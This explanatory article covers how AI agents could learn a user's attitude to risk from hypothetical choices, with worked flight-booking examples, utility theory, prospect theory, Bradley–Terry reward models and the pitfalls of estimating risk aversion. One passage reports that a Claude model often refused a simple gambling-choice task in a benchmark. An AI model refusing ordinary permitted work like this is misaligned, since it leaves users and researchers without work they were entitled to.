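# Learning a person's attitude to risk from hypothetical choices

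## What is a risk attitude, and how would a system learn one from choices?

A risk attitude is how a person trades off the average outcome of an uncertain option against the spread of its outcomes. Some people will give up a lot of average return to avoid a bad outcome, while others will give up hardly any. Economists and psychologists measure these differences with questionnaires and choices between gambles, mainly to explain how people invest or choose an occupation. The measurements are also useful for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. An agent that acts under uncertainty takes risks on its user's behalf, so its developer needs a way to decide how large those risks should be. One way is to ask the user to choose between imagined gambles and fit a model to the answers.

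### Two tickets with the same average

Flight booking is a convenient example. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Booking.com launched an agent that books trips. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for its customers. Suppose that a booking agent has narrowed its search to two tickets at the same price. One has a long layover and little chance of a missed connection, so the whole journey takes 14 hours with probability 0.4 and 16 hours with probability 0.6. The other has a short layover, so the journey takes 8 hours if all goes well, which has probability 0.4, and 20 hours otherwise. The numbers come from *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

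Economists call each ticket a lottery, meaning an option whose possible outcomes have stated probabilities. The expected value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. It is 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 16 = 15.2 hours for the long layover and 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 20 = 15.2 hours for the short one. Although the expected values are the same, the short layover's outcomes are more spread out, with a standard deviation of almost six hours compared with about one hour for the long layover.

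A risk-neutral traveller, who cares only about the average, is indifferent between the tickets. A risk-averse traveller takes the long layover, and a risk-seeking one takes the short layover for the chance of arriving in 8 hours. An assistant told only to minimise average travel time would have no reason to prefer either ticket. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, start from a similar gap between what a traveller asks for and what they want. Their traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover that the traveller never thought to rule out.

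### Utility and the price of certainty

Expected value counts outcomes in their own units, whether hours or dollars. Expected utility is the same weighted average taken over how much each outcome is worth to the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the utility of an outcome as a measure of how far that outcome is preferable to the alternatives. If a lottery has outcomes $x_i$ with probabilities $p_i$, and $u$ is the person's utility function, then

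$$EU = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

*Measuring individual risk preferences*, an IZA World of Labor overview of the measuring methods, includes a pair of gambles. The riskier one pays 100 dollars or nothing on a coin flip, and the safer one pays 70 or 20. Their expected values are 50 and 45 dollars. Someone whose utility for money is its square root gets a utility of 5 from 25 dollars and 10 from 100 dollars, so the first 25 dollars add as much utility as the next 75. A function that flattens out like this is concave. The riskier gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the safer one 0.5 × 8.37 + 0.5 × 4.47 = 6.42. This person therefore picks the safer gamble, even though its expected value is 5 dollars lower.

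The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that a person values exactly as much as the lottery. For the riskier gamble it is 25 dollars, since 25 has a utility of 5. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, or what the person would give up, on average, to avoid the uncertainty. It is also 25 dollars for the riskier gamble, but less than 4 dollars for the safer one. A risk-neutral person has a risk premium of zero, and a risk-seeking person has a negative one.

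With hours of travel, less is better. Suppose that the burden of a journey grows with the square of its length, so that the twentieth hour adds much more to it than the eighth. This traveller finds the short-layover ticket as burdensome as a guaranteed journey of 16.3 hours and the long-layover ticket as burdensome as one of just over 15.2 hours, and so prefers the long layover by the equivalent of about an hour.

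Reading a risk attitude off a curve is complicated because, as Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, someone who takes a small sure sum over a small chance of a large one may dislike risk or may simply have no use for a large sum. Clatterbuck and colleagues give an example. Nate and Kate both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as one at a dull but dependable place, and both think they have a 50 percent chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate takes the chance, but Kate books the dull place because she dislikes the gamble. A third diner, Tate, doesn't mind gambling but also books the dull place, because he dislikes the fashionable restaurant's food. An assistant that had only seen Kate and Tate make the same booking could not tell which of them would want a table at the fashionable restaurant if one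 became available.

Many economists represent both motives by the shape of the utility function. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer a separate quantity for risk, partly to distinguish Kate from Tate. Either convention can describe a traveller who picks the ticket with the long layover.

An assistant with no information about its user defaults to the tendencies of its underlying language model. Mikaelson and colleagues measured these by offering models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and sure amounts between 5 and 15. A risk-neutral model would value the gamble at 10 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, which is risk averse, and GPT-5.1 had one of 9.29. By GPT-5.6, every size of model was within half a token of risk neutrality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went against this trend and was more risk averse. Opus 5.5 was even more risk averse and often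 refused the task. The traveller's ticket could therefore depend on which company's model the developer had licensed.

An assistant that assumed a typical human attitude to risk would also pick the wrong ticket for a sizeable minority of people. In experiments that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002, which Clatterbuck and colleagues review, 56 to 81 percent of participants were risk averse, 13 to 29 percent were risk neutral and 6 to 15 percent were risk seeking, depending on the condition.

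### Prospect theory

The same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. A concave utility function accounts for the insurance, and a convex one, which gets steeper as sums grow, accounts for the lottery ticket, but a single simple curve has trouble explaining both. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is an attempt to describe how people choose rather than how they should choose. On this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they expected or already have. They give losses more weight than gains of the same size, a tendency known as loss aversion. They also give rare events more weight than their odds warrant, which helps explain why they buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

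The reference point alone can change which ticket looks better. A traveller who expected a 20-hour journey would see every possible journey as a gain, so loss aversion would not affect the choice. A traveller who expected 16 hours would see the 20-hour outcome as a loss of four hours, and if losses count double, this would make the long layover clearly better. Clatterbuck and colleagues find no consensus among behavioural economists on which theory describes people best, and they note that prospect theory fits data well partly because it has more adjustable parameters than its rivals.

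### From comparisons to a reward model

Reward learning fits a numerical score of outcomes, called a reward model, to human choices or ratings. A system then maximises that score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) for goals that people can recognise but not easily write down, such as a good backflip by a simulated robot. It later became a standard part of training chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

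Learning from choices starts with comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. Each answer took three to five seconds, and all the comparisons for a task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The flight assistant would show pairs of tickets instead.

The next step is to fit the scores, and for that a developer needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies the most common type of reward model, according to Lambert (2025) in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If options A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person chooses A is

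$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance of choosing A depends only on the gap between the two options' scores, so adding ten points to both scores would not change it. The chance is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when A leads by one point, 88 percent when it leads by two and 95 percent when it leads by three.

A program then adjusts the scores to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. For each answer, it computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the current scores gave the chosen option. The penalty is 0.13 if that option scored two points higher than the other. If it scored two points lower, the penalty is 2.13, and the program adjusts the scores to reduce it.

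Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person often picks the worse of two nearly equal options but almost never picks one that is far worse. Christiano and colleagues thought this underestimated human error, because raters make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. They therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 percent. Response error is the part of an answer that comes from slips, confusion or inattention rather than preference.

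In the last step, optimisation, the system looks for the actions that score highest. In the flight case, the reward model could score each length of journey, then score a ticket by the weighted average. If a traveller keeps choosing the narrower spread of journey times when the averages are equal, those choices will push the model towards scores in which each added hour lowers the score by more than the one before. An assistant that maximises those scores will then buy tickets with long layovers. Lambert traces the justification for this procedure to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences between lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the person does. Lambert adds that it is doubtful whether human preferences meet several of these conditions.

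Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons from a population of users, so the trained system reflects that population's preferences, as *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) explains. Pooling would obscure the individual traveller's attitude to risk, which the flight assistant needs to know. The assistant has to learn it from that traveller's answers, and few travellers will sit through the several hundred to several thousand comparisons that Christiano and colleagues asked of each contractor.

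### Questions about journeys nobody will make

Christiano and colleagues' contractors had no stake in whether the robot landed on its feet. A traveller who answers an assistant's questions about imaginary tickets is in much the same position. The assistant asks about imaginary tickets because it needs a series of comparisons before its first booking, while most people fly only a few times a year and each real booking yields one choice. A hypothetical choice is one whose outcome the chooser will not receive.

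Economists distrust people's ratings of their own attitudes because people lose no money by answering falsely or carelessly. IZA World of Labor gives the example of generosity: a person may rate themselves as very generous on a ten-point scale, then keep the money when an experimenter gives them 100 dollars and asks how much should go to charity. Experimenters can test attitudes to risk in a similar way with incentivised choices, which they pay out, or may pay out, in real money. Someone who wants to look cautious in an incentivised task has to accept lower average earnings.

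Paying out every answer would be expensive, so experimenters commonly draw one at random and pay only that one. Ellis and Huang did this in an experiment where AI agents chose between lotteries for people. Subjects first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and wrote instructions for an agent. Agents given either the choices or the instructions then chose from 13 new pairs on each subject's behalf, and the subjects chose from the same new pairs themselves. A random draw picked one of these sets of decisions and then one decision within it, and the subject received whatever the chosen lottery paid. Because any decision on the new pairs might determine their payment, subjects had reason to choose sincerely there and to give the agents good information beforehand. They earned $12 on average, including a flat fee of $5.

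Clatterbuck and colleagues expect that AI calibration will not use such payments. A company would probably not put a customer through a real 20-hour journey just to encourage honest answers to a questionnaire.

### The case against hypothetical choices

The validity of a measure of risk attitude is the extent to which it captures a person's attitude to risk. Researchers can assess it by checking whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and whether it predicts what people do outside the test (predictive validity). Reliability is the share of the variation in scores between people that is not random error. Researchers check it by giving the same test twice, or by giving two versions that should agree. High reliability does not guarantee validity. If a lottery quiz mostly measures skill at multiplying probabilities, people will get the same scores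 each time they take it, but the scores will be a poor measure of their taste for risk.

Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt hypothetical choices on both counts. They split the calibration of an agent into eliciting a user's judgements, fitting a model of the risk attitude behind them, and using the model to choose actions. They think most of the trouble comes from the human side, so better machine learning may not fix it. They write, "Fitting a model to people's hypothetical choices among lotteries is a flawed approach." They expect models trained on such data to overfit, fitting quirks of the questions as if they were features of the person, and would rather start from people's own ratings of their willingness to take risks. The sections below examine their four reasons.

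The first is that the tasks are complex. In a multiple price list, a standard format, a person chooses between two lotteries in each row of an ordered list, and the row where they switch sides indicates their risk attitude. With tickets like the two above, every row would present four journey times and their probabilities. Lottery complexity is how hard an option is to evaluate, for example because it has many outcomes. According to IZA World of Labor, mistakes on harder tasks can bias an estimate in one direction as well as make it noisier.

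Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry about cognitive overload, which occurs when choosing demands too much of a person's attention or working memory. An overloaded user may guess, favour options by their place in the list, or abandon the questions halfway. Random errors average out over enough answers, but a reward model would treat consistent errors in one direction as a taste for risk or a dislike of it.

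Their third objection is that people choose differently when the choice is hypothetical. They cite Holt and Laury's finding that people avoided risk more when the money was real, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only then. A traveller asked a hypothetical question might tell the assistant to risk the short layover, then be dismayed when it books that ticket.

Finally, different methods give different results. People appear more risk averse when they sell a lottery than when they buy one, and even the ranking of a group from most to least cautious can change with the task. The assistant's estimate of the traveller's risk attitude would then depend on which questions its developer chose.

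## What can a reward model recover from choices between uncertain outcomes?

Clatterbuck and colleagues' four objections all concern the quality of people's answers. But even if a traveller answered every question honestly, attentively and as many times as the developer wanted, the answers could fit more than one attitude to risk. Econometricians say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited supply of the data would leave only one possible value for it. Whether choices identify a risk attitude depends on the options in the questions and on what the developer assumes about how people choose.

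### Comparisons between sure outcomes

Questions about certain outcomes are the easiest to answer, but the answers contain no information about a person's attitude to risk. Given a choice between a journey of exactly 8 hours and one of exactly 14, cautious and reckless travellers both take the shorter one. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these answers still produces a curve of scores, and a system that maximises the average score treats the shape of that curve as the person's attitude to risk.

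To see where the shape comes from, rearrange the Bradley–Terry formula so that the gap between two scores is on the left:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

Now take sure journeys of 8, 14 and 20 hours. A system choosing between a sure 14 hours and a coin flip between 8 and 20 hours compares $r_{14}$ with the average of $r_8$ and $r_{20}$. It takes the coin flip if

$$r_8 - r_{14} > r_{14} - r_{20}$$

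By the formula above, this happens exactly when the traveller picks 8 hours over 14 more reliably than 14 hours over 20. Whether the system gambles therefore depends on how consistently the traveller picks the shorter of two journeys of known length.

This can lead the assistant to buy the wrong ticket. Suppose the traveller's slips depend on the ratio between two journey times, so that they pick 8 hours over 14 in 90 percent of cases but 14 over 20 in only 81 percent. If the 14-hour journey scores 0, the 8-hour one scores 2.24, the 16-hour one −0.53 and the 20-hour one −1.43. The short-layover ticket, with a 40 percent chance of 8 hours and a 60 percent chance of 20, averages 0.04. The long-layover ticket, with 14 or 16 hours, averages −0.32. The assistant therefore buys the short layover, even though this could be the traveller whose burden grows with the square of the hours and who prefers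 the long layover. The answers don't rule this out, because the pattern of slips need not follow the traveller's feelings about gambles.

A traveller who always chooses the shorter journey causes a different problem. Widening any gap between scores makes that traveller's answers more probable, so the best-fitting gaps are infinite. In practice the developer's settings, such as a penalty on large scores, determine the shape of the curve.

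*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves general results of this kind for sequences of actions. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. Comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors are more informative because they also reveal the size of the gaps in value between outcomes. But this extra information comes entirely from the assumed form of the errors, and the paper notes that many other forms would not supply it.

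How often people choose an outcome also appears to be a poor guide to how much it matters to them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two improvements to a chatbot's replies, one that removes an obvious spelling mistake and one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Almost everyone would prefer the better reply in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements the same value. Whitfill and Slocum had five people state how much they would pay for the better reply in each of more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained only on choices, which suggests that the amounts contain information missing from the choices.

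Amounts of money don't reveal a person's attitude to risk. If an assistant scored each journey by how much the traveller would pay for it and maximised the average score, it would be risk neutral in dollars, however much the traveller disliked gambles.

Christiano and colleagues' video clips are sure outcomes, since each clip shows one thing that the robot did and not the range of things it might have done. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied tests of risk-taking to Christiano and colleagues' agent in simple grid worlds. They warn that the way the questions are structured may leave the preference data with no information about risk, and that the learning algorithm does not explicitly represent risk either.

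### What lotteries add

Lotteries fill this gap. We can offer the traveller a choice between a journey that certainly takes 14 hours and one that takes 8 hours with probability $p$ and 20 hours otherwise, then adjust $p$ until they are indifferent. If we set the utility of 20 hours at 0 and that of 8 hours at 1, the lottery's expected utility is $p$, so the utility of 14 hours must also be $p$.

A risk-neutral traveller is indifferent at $p = 0.5$. The traveller whose burden grows with the square of the hours needs better odds, $p = 0.61$. The scores fitted above to sure journeys imply $p = 0.39$, so an assistant using them would accept odds that this traveller would refuse.

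Repeating the question for other journey times traces out the whole curve. In Skalse and colleagues' framework, a full set of choices between lotteries determines the utility of each complete sequence of events, except for the scale's zero and unit. An expected-utility maximiser needs no more information than this. The result assumes that the person also maximises expected utility.

Real decisions made under uncertainty can replace lottery questions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $q$ be the probability that the patient is having one, $c$ the loss from treating someone who is not, and $1 - c$ the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The expected loss is $(1 - q)c$ from treating and $q(1 - c)$ from not treating, so the doctor should treat whenever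 $q$ is at least $c$. If a doctor starts treating at a probability of 10 percent, then $c$ is 0.1, and that doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

An observer can learn about this trade-off only from cases close to the threshold, because every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and sends home one who certainly isn't. Laidlaw and Russell show that the number of decisions an observer needs is proportional to $1/(p_c \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the margin of error and $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. Halving the margin of error therefore doubles the number of decisions needed, and if all cases are clear-cut, no number is enough. They also show that an observer can sometimes recover the trade-off from a doctor who ignores part of the evidence, given some assumptions about which rules the doctor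 might be using.

A whole utility curve contains much more to infer than a single trade-off between two mistakes. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) studies a system that already knows how a person scores each step of a task and has to infer their risk attitude from their behaviour. In a task without randomness, a risk attitude has no effect on the best course of action. In a single task with randomness, many utility functions may fit the behaviour equally well. A traveller who buys the long-layover ticket, for example, rules out only the curves on which the short layover is better. Two of the remaining functions can lead to entirely different courses of action in a new task. Observing optimal behaviour in every possible task would leave only one function.

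*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) says the main obstacle to using learned rewards for new purposes is that a set of rewards remains equally plausible, and it proposes a way to act that is robust to this ambiguity. For instance, a cautious assistant might look for a ticket that does tolerably well under every attitude to risk consistent with the traveller's answers.

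The questions also have to cover the relevant range of outcomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry fit identifies differences in reward only for the kinds of options that people compared. Choices among journeys of 8 to 20 hours don't reveal how bad two days stranded in an airport would be, although that may be the risk the traveller cares about most.

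Even a well-measured curve may reflect a person's circumstances as well as their tastes. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) analyses people who have a fallback that the observer cannot see. Suppose that a traveller can always abandon a bad connection and stay with a friend. A very late arrival then costs less than it would otherwise, so the traveller accepts more risk. If $v$ is the true utility of a prize $x$ and $G(x)$ is the chance that the fallback is worth less than $x$, an extra dollar of prize helps only when the fallback is worse. The slope of the utility function that the choices reveal is therefore

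$$u'(x) = v'(x)\,G(x)$$

Because $G$ rises with $x$, the revealed curve bends less than the true one. The person is at least as risk averse as their choices suggest, but the choices alone don't show how much more risk averse they are. An assistant that applied the revealed attitude in a city where the traveller has no friends would take too much risk.

### Risk aversion in tasks with several steps

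A system that recovers a person's utility curve may still be unable to use it as an ordinary reward. Reinforcement learning systems usually receive a reward at each step that depends only on the current situation and action, and they maximise the average total reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that rewards of this form cannot in general reproduce a risk-averse ranking of policies based on a curved utility of the total reward.

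Suppose an assistant books each leg of a trip separately and penalises it by the square of its length in hours. Two 4-hour legs get a penalty of 16 each, or 32 in total, while a single 8-hour flight gets 64. A traveller who cares about total time would find both trips equally burdensome. How bad one more hour is for this traveller also depends on how long they have already been travelling, and a separate reward for each leg doesn't account for that.

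Lazzati and Metelli found some evidence of such dependence in people. They asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point of a five-step task with monetary rewards, depending on how much they had earned so far. Ten gave at least some answers that changed with their earnings. A developer can handle this by adding the running total to the description of the situation, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the task, so Lazzati and Metelli round the rewards to a grid. Tracking total hours would be easy for a journey with two or three legs.

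### When people do not maximise expected utility

The lottery method above assumes that the traveller weights each outcome by its stated probability. Under prospect theory, the same choice can have several explanations. Someone who refuses a small risk of a collision may think collisions are terrible, overweight small probabilities, or weigh losses much more heavily than gains.

A delivery robot could take a shortcut through a crowd, with a 1 percent risk of a collision. Its owner considers a collision as bad as a delay of 100 minutes. An owner who maximised expected utility would approve the shortcut if it saved more than 1 minute, since 0.01 × 100 = 1.

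Now suppose that the owner distorts probabilities according to a formula proposed by Drazen Prelec, with an exponent of 0.69:

$$w(p) = \exp\!\left(-(-\ln p)^{0.69}\right)$$

This gives a 1 percent risk a weight of about 0.057. If the owner also counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the combined weight is about 0.13. If we treat the time saved as a certain gain and value as proportional to size, the owner approves the shortcut only if it saves about 13 minutes. A learner that assumes expected utility divides 13 minutes by 1 percent and infers that a collision is as bad as a delay of about 1,300 minutes, which is 13 times too large.

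The inflated penalty reproduces the owner's choices when the risk is 1 percent, but it is wrong for other risks. At a 50 percent risk, Prelec's formula gives a weight of 0.46, and loss aversion raises it to 1.04. The owner would demand a saving of about 104 minutes to accept the risk, whereas the learner predicts about 640. The learner overstates the owner's aversion about sixfold, so the robot would turn down large savings that its owner would take.

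These factors depend on details that a developer would have to guess. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value of 0.69 for losses using their own weighting formula, which gives a 1 percent risk a weight of about 0.040 and makes the inferred penalty about 9 times too large. The error also depends on the owner's reference point. If the owner thinks of the longer route as a loss of time, rather than of the shortcut as a gain, loss aversion multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The penalty inferred with Prelec's formula is then 5.7 times too large.

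Probability weighting would also mislead an observer of Laidlaw and Russell's doctor. If the doctor starts treating at a 10 percent probability of a heart attack, an observer who assumes undistorted probabilities would infer that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Under Prelec's formula, the doctor considers it only 4.8 times as bad.

Better questions can separate some of these explanations. If the owner states the savings they need at both 1 percent and 50 percent risk, their answers imply penalties of about 1,300 and 207 minutes. No single penalty fits both answers, so the owner isn't weighting outcomes by their probabilities. To isolate loss aversion, the developer also has to compare choices that trade a loss against a gain with choices that trade one loss against another.

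Noise in the answers adds another ambiguity. Suppose the owner is offered a shortcut that saves 10 minutes and rejects it 60 percent of the time. If each minute saved raises the log odds of accepting by 0.1, avoiding the risk is worth about 14 minutes to the owner. If the owner is less consistent and each minute raises them by only 0.01, avoiding it is worth about 51. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to ask about several savings and see how much the acceptance rate changes as the saving grows.

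Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested how much harm the wrong assumption does. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in two-dimensional corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. In each scene the robot had seven possible actions, such as stopping or turning left. The team simulated each action 50 times to get a range of outcomes, and described each outcome by five features, including the number of collisions and progress towards the goal.

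Artificial users then chose between two actions at a time. Some maximised expected utility, some followed prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values, and some followed it with stronger distortions, including a loss aversion of 3. Two learners fitted rewards to these choices with a Bradley–Terry model. One assumed that users maximised expected utility, while the other estimated the parameters of prospect theory along with the rewards. Tung and colleagues tested the learners on new scenes and measured regret, meaning how much worse the learner's chosen action was than the user's own choice.

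Averaged over five random seeds, each learner outperformed the other on users who matched its assumptions. With users who followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as the number of choices grew, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. With users who maximised expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters, which can increase the data it needs. The more flexible theory therefore isn't always the safer choice for a developer, particularly if each user answers only a few questions.

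The experiment used artificial users instead of people, and they followed one of the learners' formulas exactly. It therefore shows how much worse a learner does when its formula doesn't match the user's, but not which formula best describes people. It is also a weak test for very rare accidents. If a collision has a true probability of 1 percent, there is a 61 percent chance that 50 simulated runs will include no collisions. If they include any, the estimated probability is at least 2 percent.

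An earlier study with real people shows how caution can become part of a reward function. Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had 23 students in Beijing pump up virtual balloons, earning points with each pump but losing them if the balloon burst. The best strategy was to stop after 64 pumps, but the students averaged 29. The fitted model represented the difference between cautious and bold students as different weights on features of the game, such as whether the balloon had burst at the same point in the previous round. It had no separate parameter for risk. The weights describe behaviour in the balloon game but would be hard to apply to choosing a flight.

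### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

If each user answers only a few questions, a developer may want to estimate one number instead of a whole curve. A common choice in economics is the utility function

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures risk aversion and $u(x) = \ln x$ when $\rho = 1$. A value of zero is risk neutral, and higher values are more risk averse. The developer puts the expected utilities into the Bradley–Terry formula, which economists call a logit model when they use it this way, and looks for the $\rho$ that best fits the answers.

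*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2018) shows a serious flaw in this method. Past a certain point, raising $\rho$ makes the model predict that a person will choose the riskier option more often.

A person chooses between a sure 40 dollars and a gamble with an even chance of 100 or 10, with errors of the standard Bradley–Terry size. At $\rho = 1$, the sure amount has a utility of 3.69 and the gamble has an expected utility of 3.45. The gap of 0.24 gives a 56 percent chance of the safe choice. At $\rho = 2$, the utilities are −0.025 and −0.055, so the gap is 0.03 and the chance falls to 51 percent. At $\rho = 3$, the gap is 0.002 and the chance is 50 percent. Someone with $\rho = 3$ values the gamble about as much as a sure 14 dollars, yet the model predicts that they will turn down the sure 40 dollars half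 the time.

This happens because $\rho$ controls the size of the utilities as well as the shape of the curve. As *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) explains, the expected utility of every lottery shrinks towards zero as risk aversion grows, so the options become equally likely to be chosen. The unit of money matters for the same reason. If amounts are in cents instead of dollars, the utility gap at $\rho = 2$ is 100 times smaller, and the predicted chance of the safe choice drops from 51 percent to 50.01 percent.

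This causes two problems for estimation. First, two people with very different attitudes to risk can make the safe choice equally often. The chance of the safe choice is 51 percent both when $\rho = 2$ and when $\rho$ is about 0.65. Second, with the size of the errors fixed, no value of $\rho$ in this example gives the safe choice a chance above 56 percent. If someone took the 40 dollars nine times out of ten, the best-fitting $\rho$ would be about 0.92, however risk averse they really were.

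Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the reversal occurs for every pair of lotteries in which the less risk averse prefer one and the more risk averse prefer the other. It can start at ordinary levels of risk aversion. In an earlier experiment, people chose between an even chance of 3,850 or 100 and an even chance of 2,000 or 1,600. For this pair, the predicted chance of choosing the riskier lottery starts to rise with $\rho$ once $\rho$ exceeds 0.29. Using data from all 253 subjects in that experiment, the standard method estimated an average $\rho$ of 0.66, while a method without the flaw estimated 0.75. For the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The standard method therefore underestimates risk aversion most for the people whom an assistant could harm most by taking too much risk.

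Their remedy is to put the randomness in the risk attitude rather than in the utilities. In a random parameter model, a person's $\rho$ varies slightly between choices, and they always pick the best option for their current $\rho$. In the 40-dollar example, anyone with a $\rho$ above about 0.64 prefers the sure amount, so the chance of choosing it is the chance that the person's current $\rho$ is above that threshold. This chance always rises with their typical $\rho$.

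Two other remedies keep the errors in the comparison but change its scale. One, proposed by the economist Nathaniel Wilcox, divides the utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes on offer. The other compares certainty equivalents, so the gap is in dollars. The table gives the chance of choosing the sure 40 dollars under each approach. The error size is 10 dollars for certainty equivalents and 1 for every other approach.

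| Where the errors enter | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 2$ | $\rho = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities (standard logit) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The risk-aversion parameter | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Utilities divided by their range | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Certainty equivalents | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

All three remedies work in this example, but none is a complete solution. Random parameters cannot account for some ordinary mistakes. Every risk-averse traveller prefers the airline ticket with the long layover, so if a traveller's $\rho$ can take only risk-averse values, the model gives the short layover zero probability, and a single careless click would contradict it. Modellers usually add a small separate probability of error. Wilcox's rescaling can fail when two options have more than three possible outcomes between them, and the two tickets have four.

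Certainty equivalents work in the table because one option is a sure amount. If both options are risky and share the same worst outcome, both certainty equivalents approach that outcome as $\rho$ grows, so the difference between them shrinks toward zero again.

*Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) shows that estimating each person's error size along with their risk aversion does not solve the problem raised by Apesteguia and Ballester. In its example, Anne has a $\rho$ of 0.8 and makes smaller errors, while Bob has a $\rho$ of 0.3 and makes larger ones. Offered a sure 8 dollars or an even chance of 4 or 12, Anne takes the sure amount 60 percent of the time and Bob 57 percent, as expected, since she is more risk averse. If all the amounts triple, the model predicts that Anne takes the sure amount 62 percent of the time and Bob 65 percent.

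The reversal happens because tripling the stakes multiplies Anne's utility gap by $3^{0.2}$, or 1.25, and Bob's by $3^{0.7}$, or 2.16. At high enough stakes, Bob's larger gap outweighs his larger errors. Sung and Wincelberg prove that such a reversal exists for any two different values of $\rho$, whatever the size and shape of each person's errors. It persists even if the errors vary between pairs of lotteries, as long as similar pairs have similar errors. Switching to certainty equivalents doesn't remove it either. An assistant that learned from small hypothetical stakes could therefore rank its users correctly on those questions, then predict the opposite ranking for expensive bookings.

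*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) proposes a weaker condition than Apesteguia and Ballester's for judging whether a model handles risk aversion sensibly, one that allows some of these reversals. Sung and Wincelberg prefer to change the utility function. They show that if person A is more risk averse than person B, reversals are unavoidable when the ratio of their curvatures, $u_B''(x)/u_A''(x)$, has no upper limit. For the standard function, this ratio grows with the stakes as $x^{\rho_A - \rho_B}$, but it stays bounded in some other families, including certain mixtures of two power functions. Reversals are not inevitable in those families, but they can still occur if A makes much larger errors than B.

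A reward model that gives every outcome its own score doesn't have the ceiling on risk aversion, because it can widen the gaps between scores without changing the shape of the curve. It could fit the person who takes the sure 40 dollars nine times out of ten. But it needs enough answers to estimate each score separately, and it has no formula for extending the scores to amounts the person never considered.

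## How do the standard choice tasks turn answers into a risk estimate?

Fitting a whole utility curve or a single value of $\rho$ starts with a set of questions. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider three formats for hypothetical choices: the multiple price list, random lottery pairs and ordered lottery selection. In a fourth format, direct valuation, people state what a lottery is worth to them. Some formats need one answer and others need dozens, and a careless answer distorts the estimate differently in each.

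### The Holt–Laury list

The best-known multiple price list comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Each of its ten rows offers a choice between a safe option that pays 2.00 or 1.60 dollars and a risky option that pays 3.85 or 0.10 dollars. In each row, both options have the same chance of paying their higher prize, and that chance rises from 1/10 in the top row to 10/10 in the bottom row.

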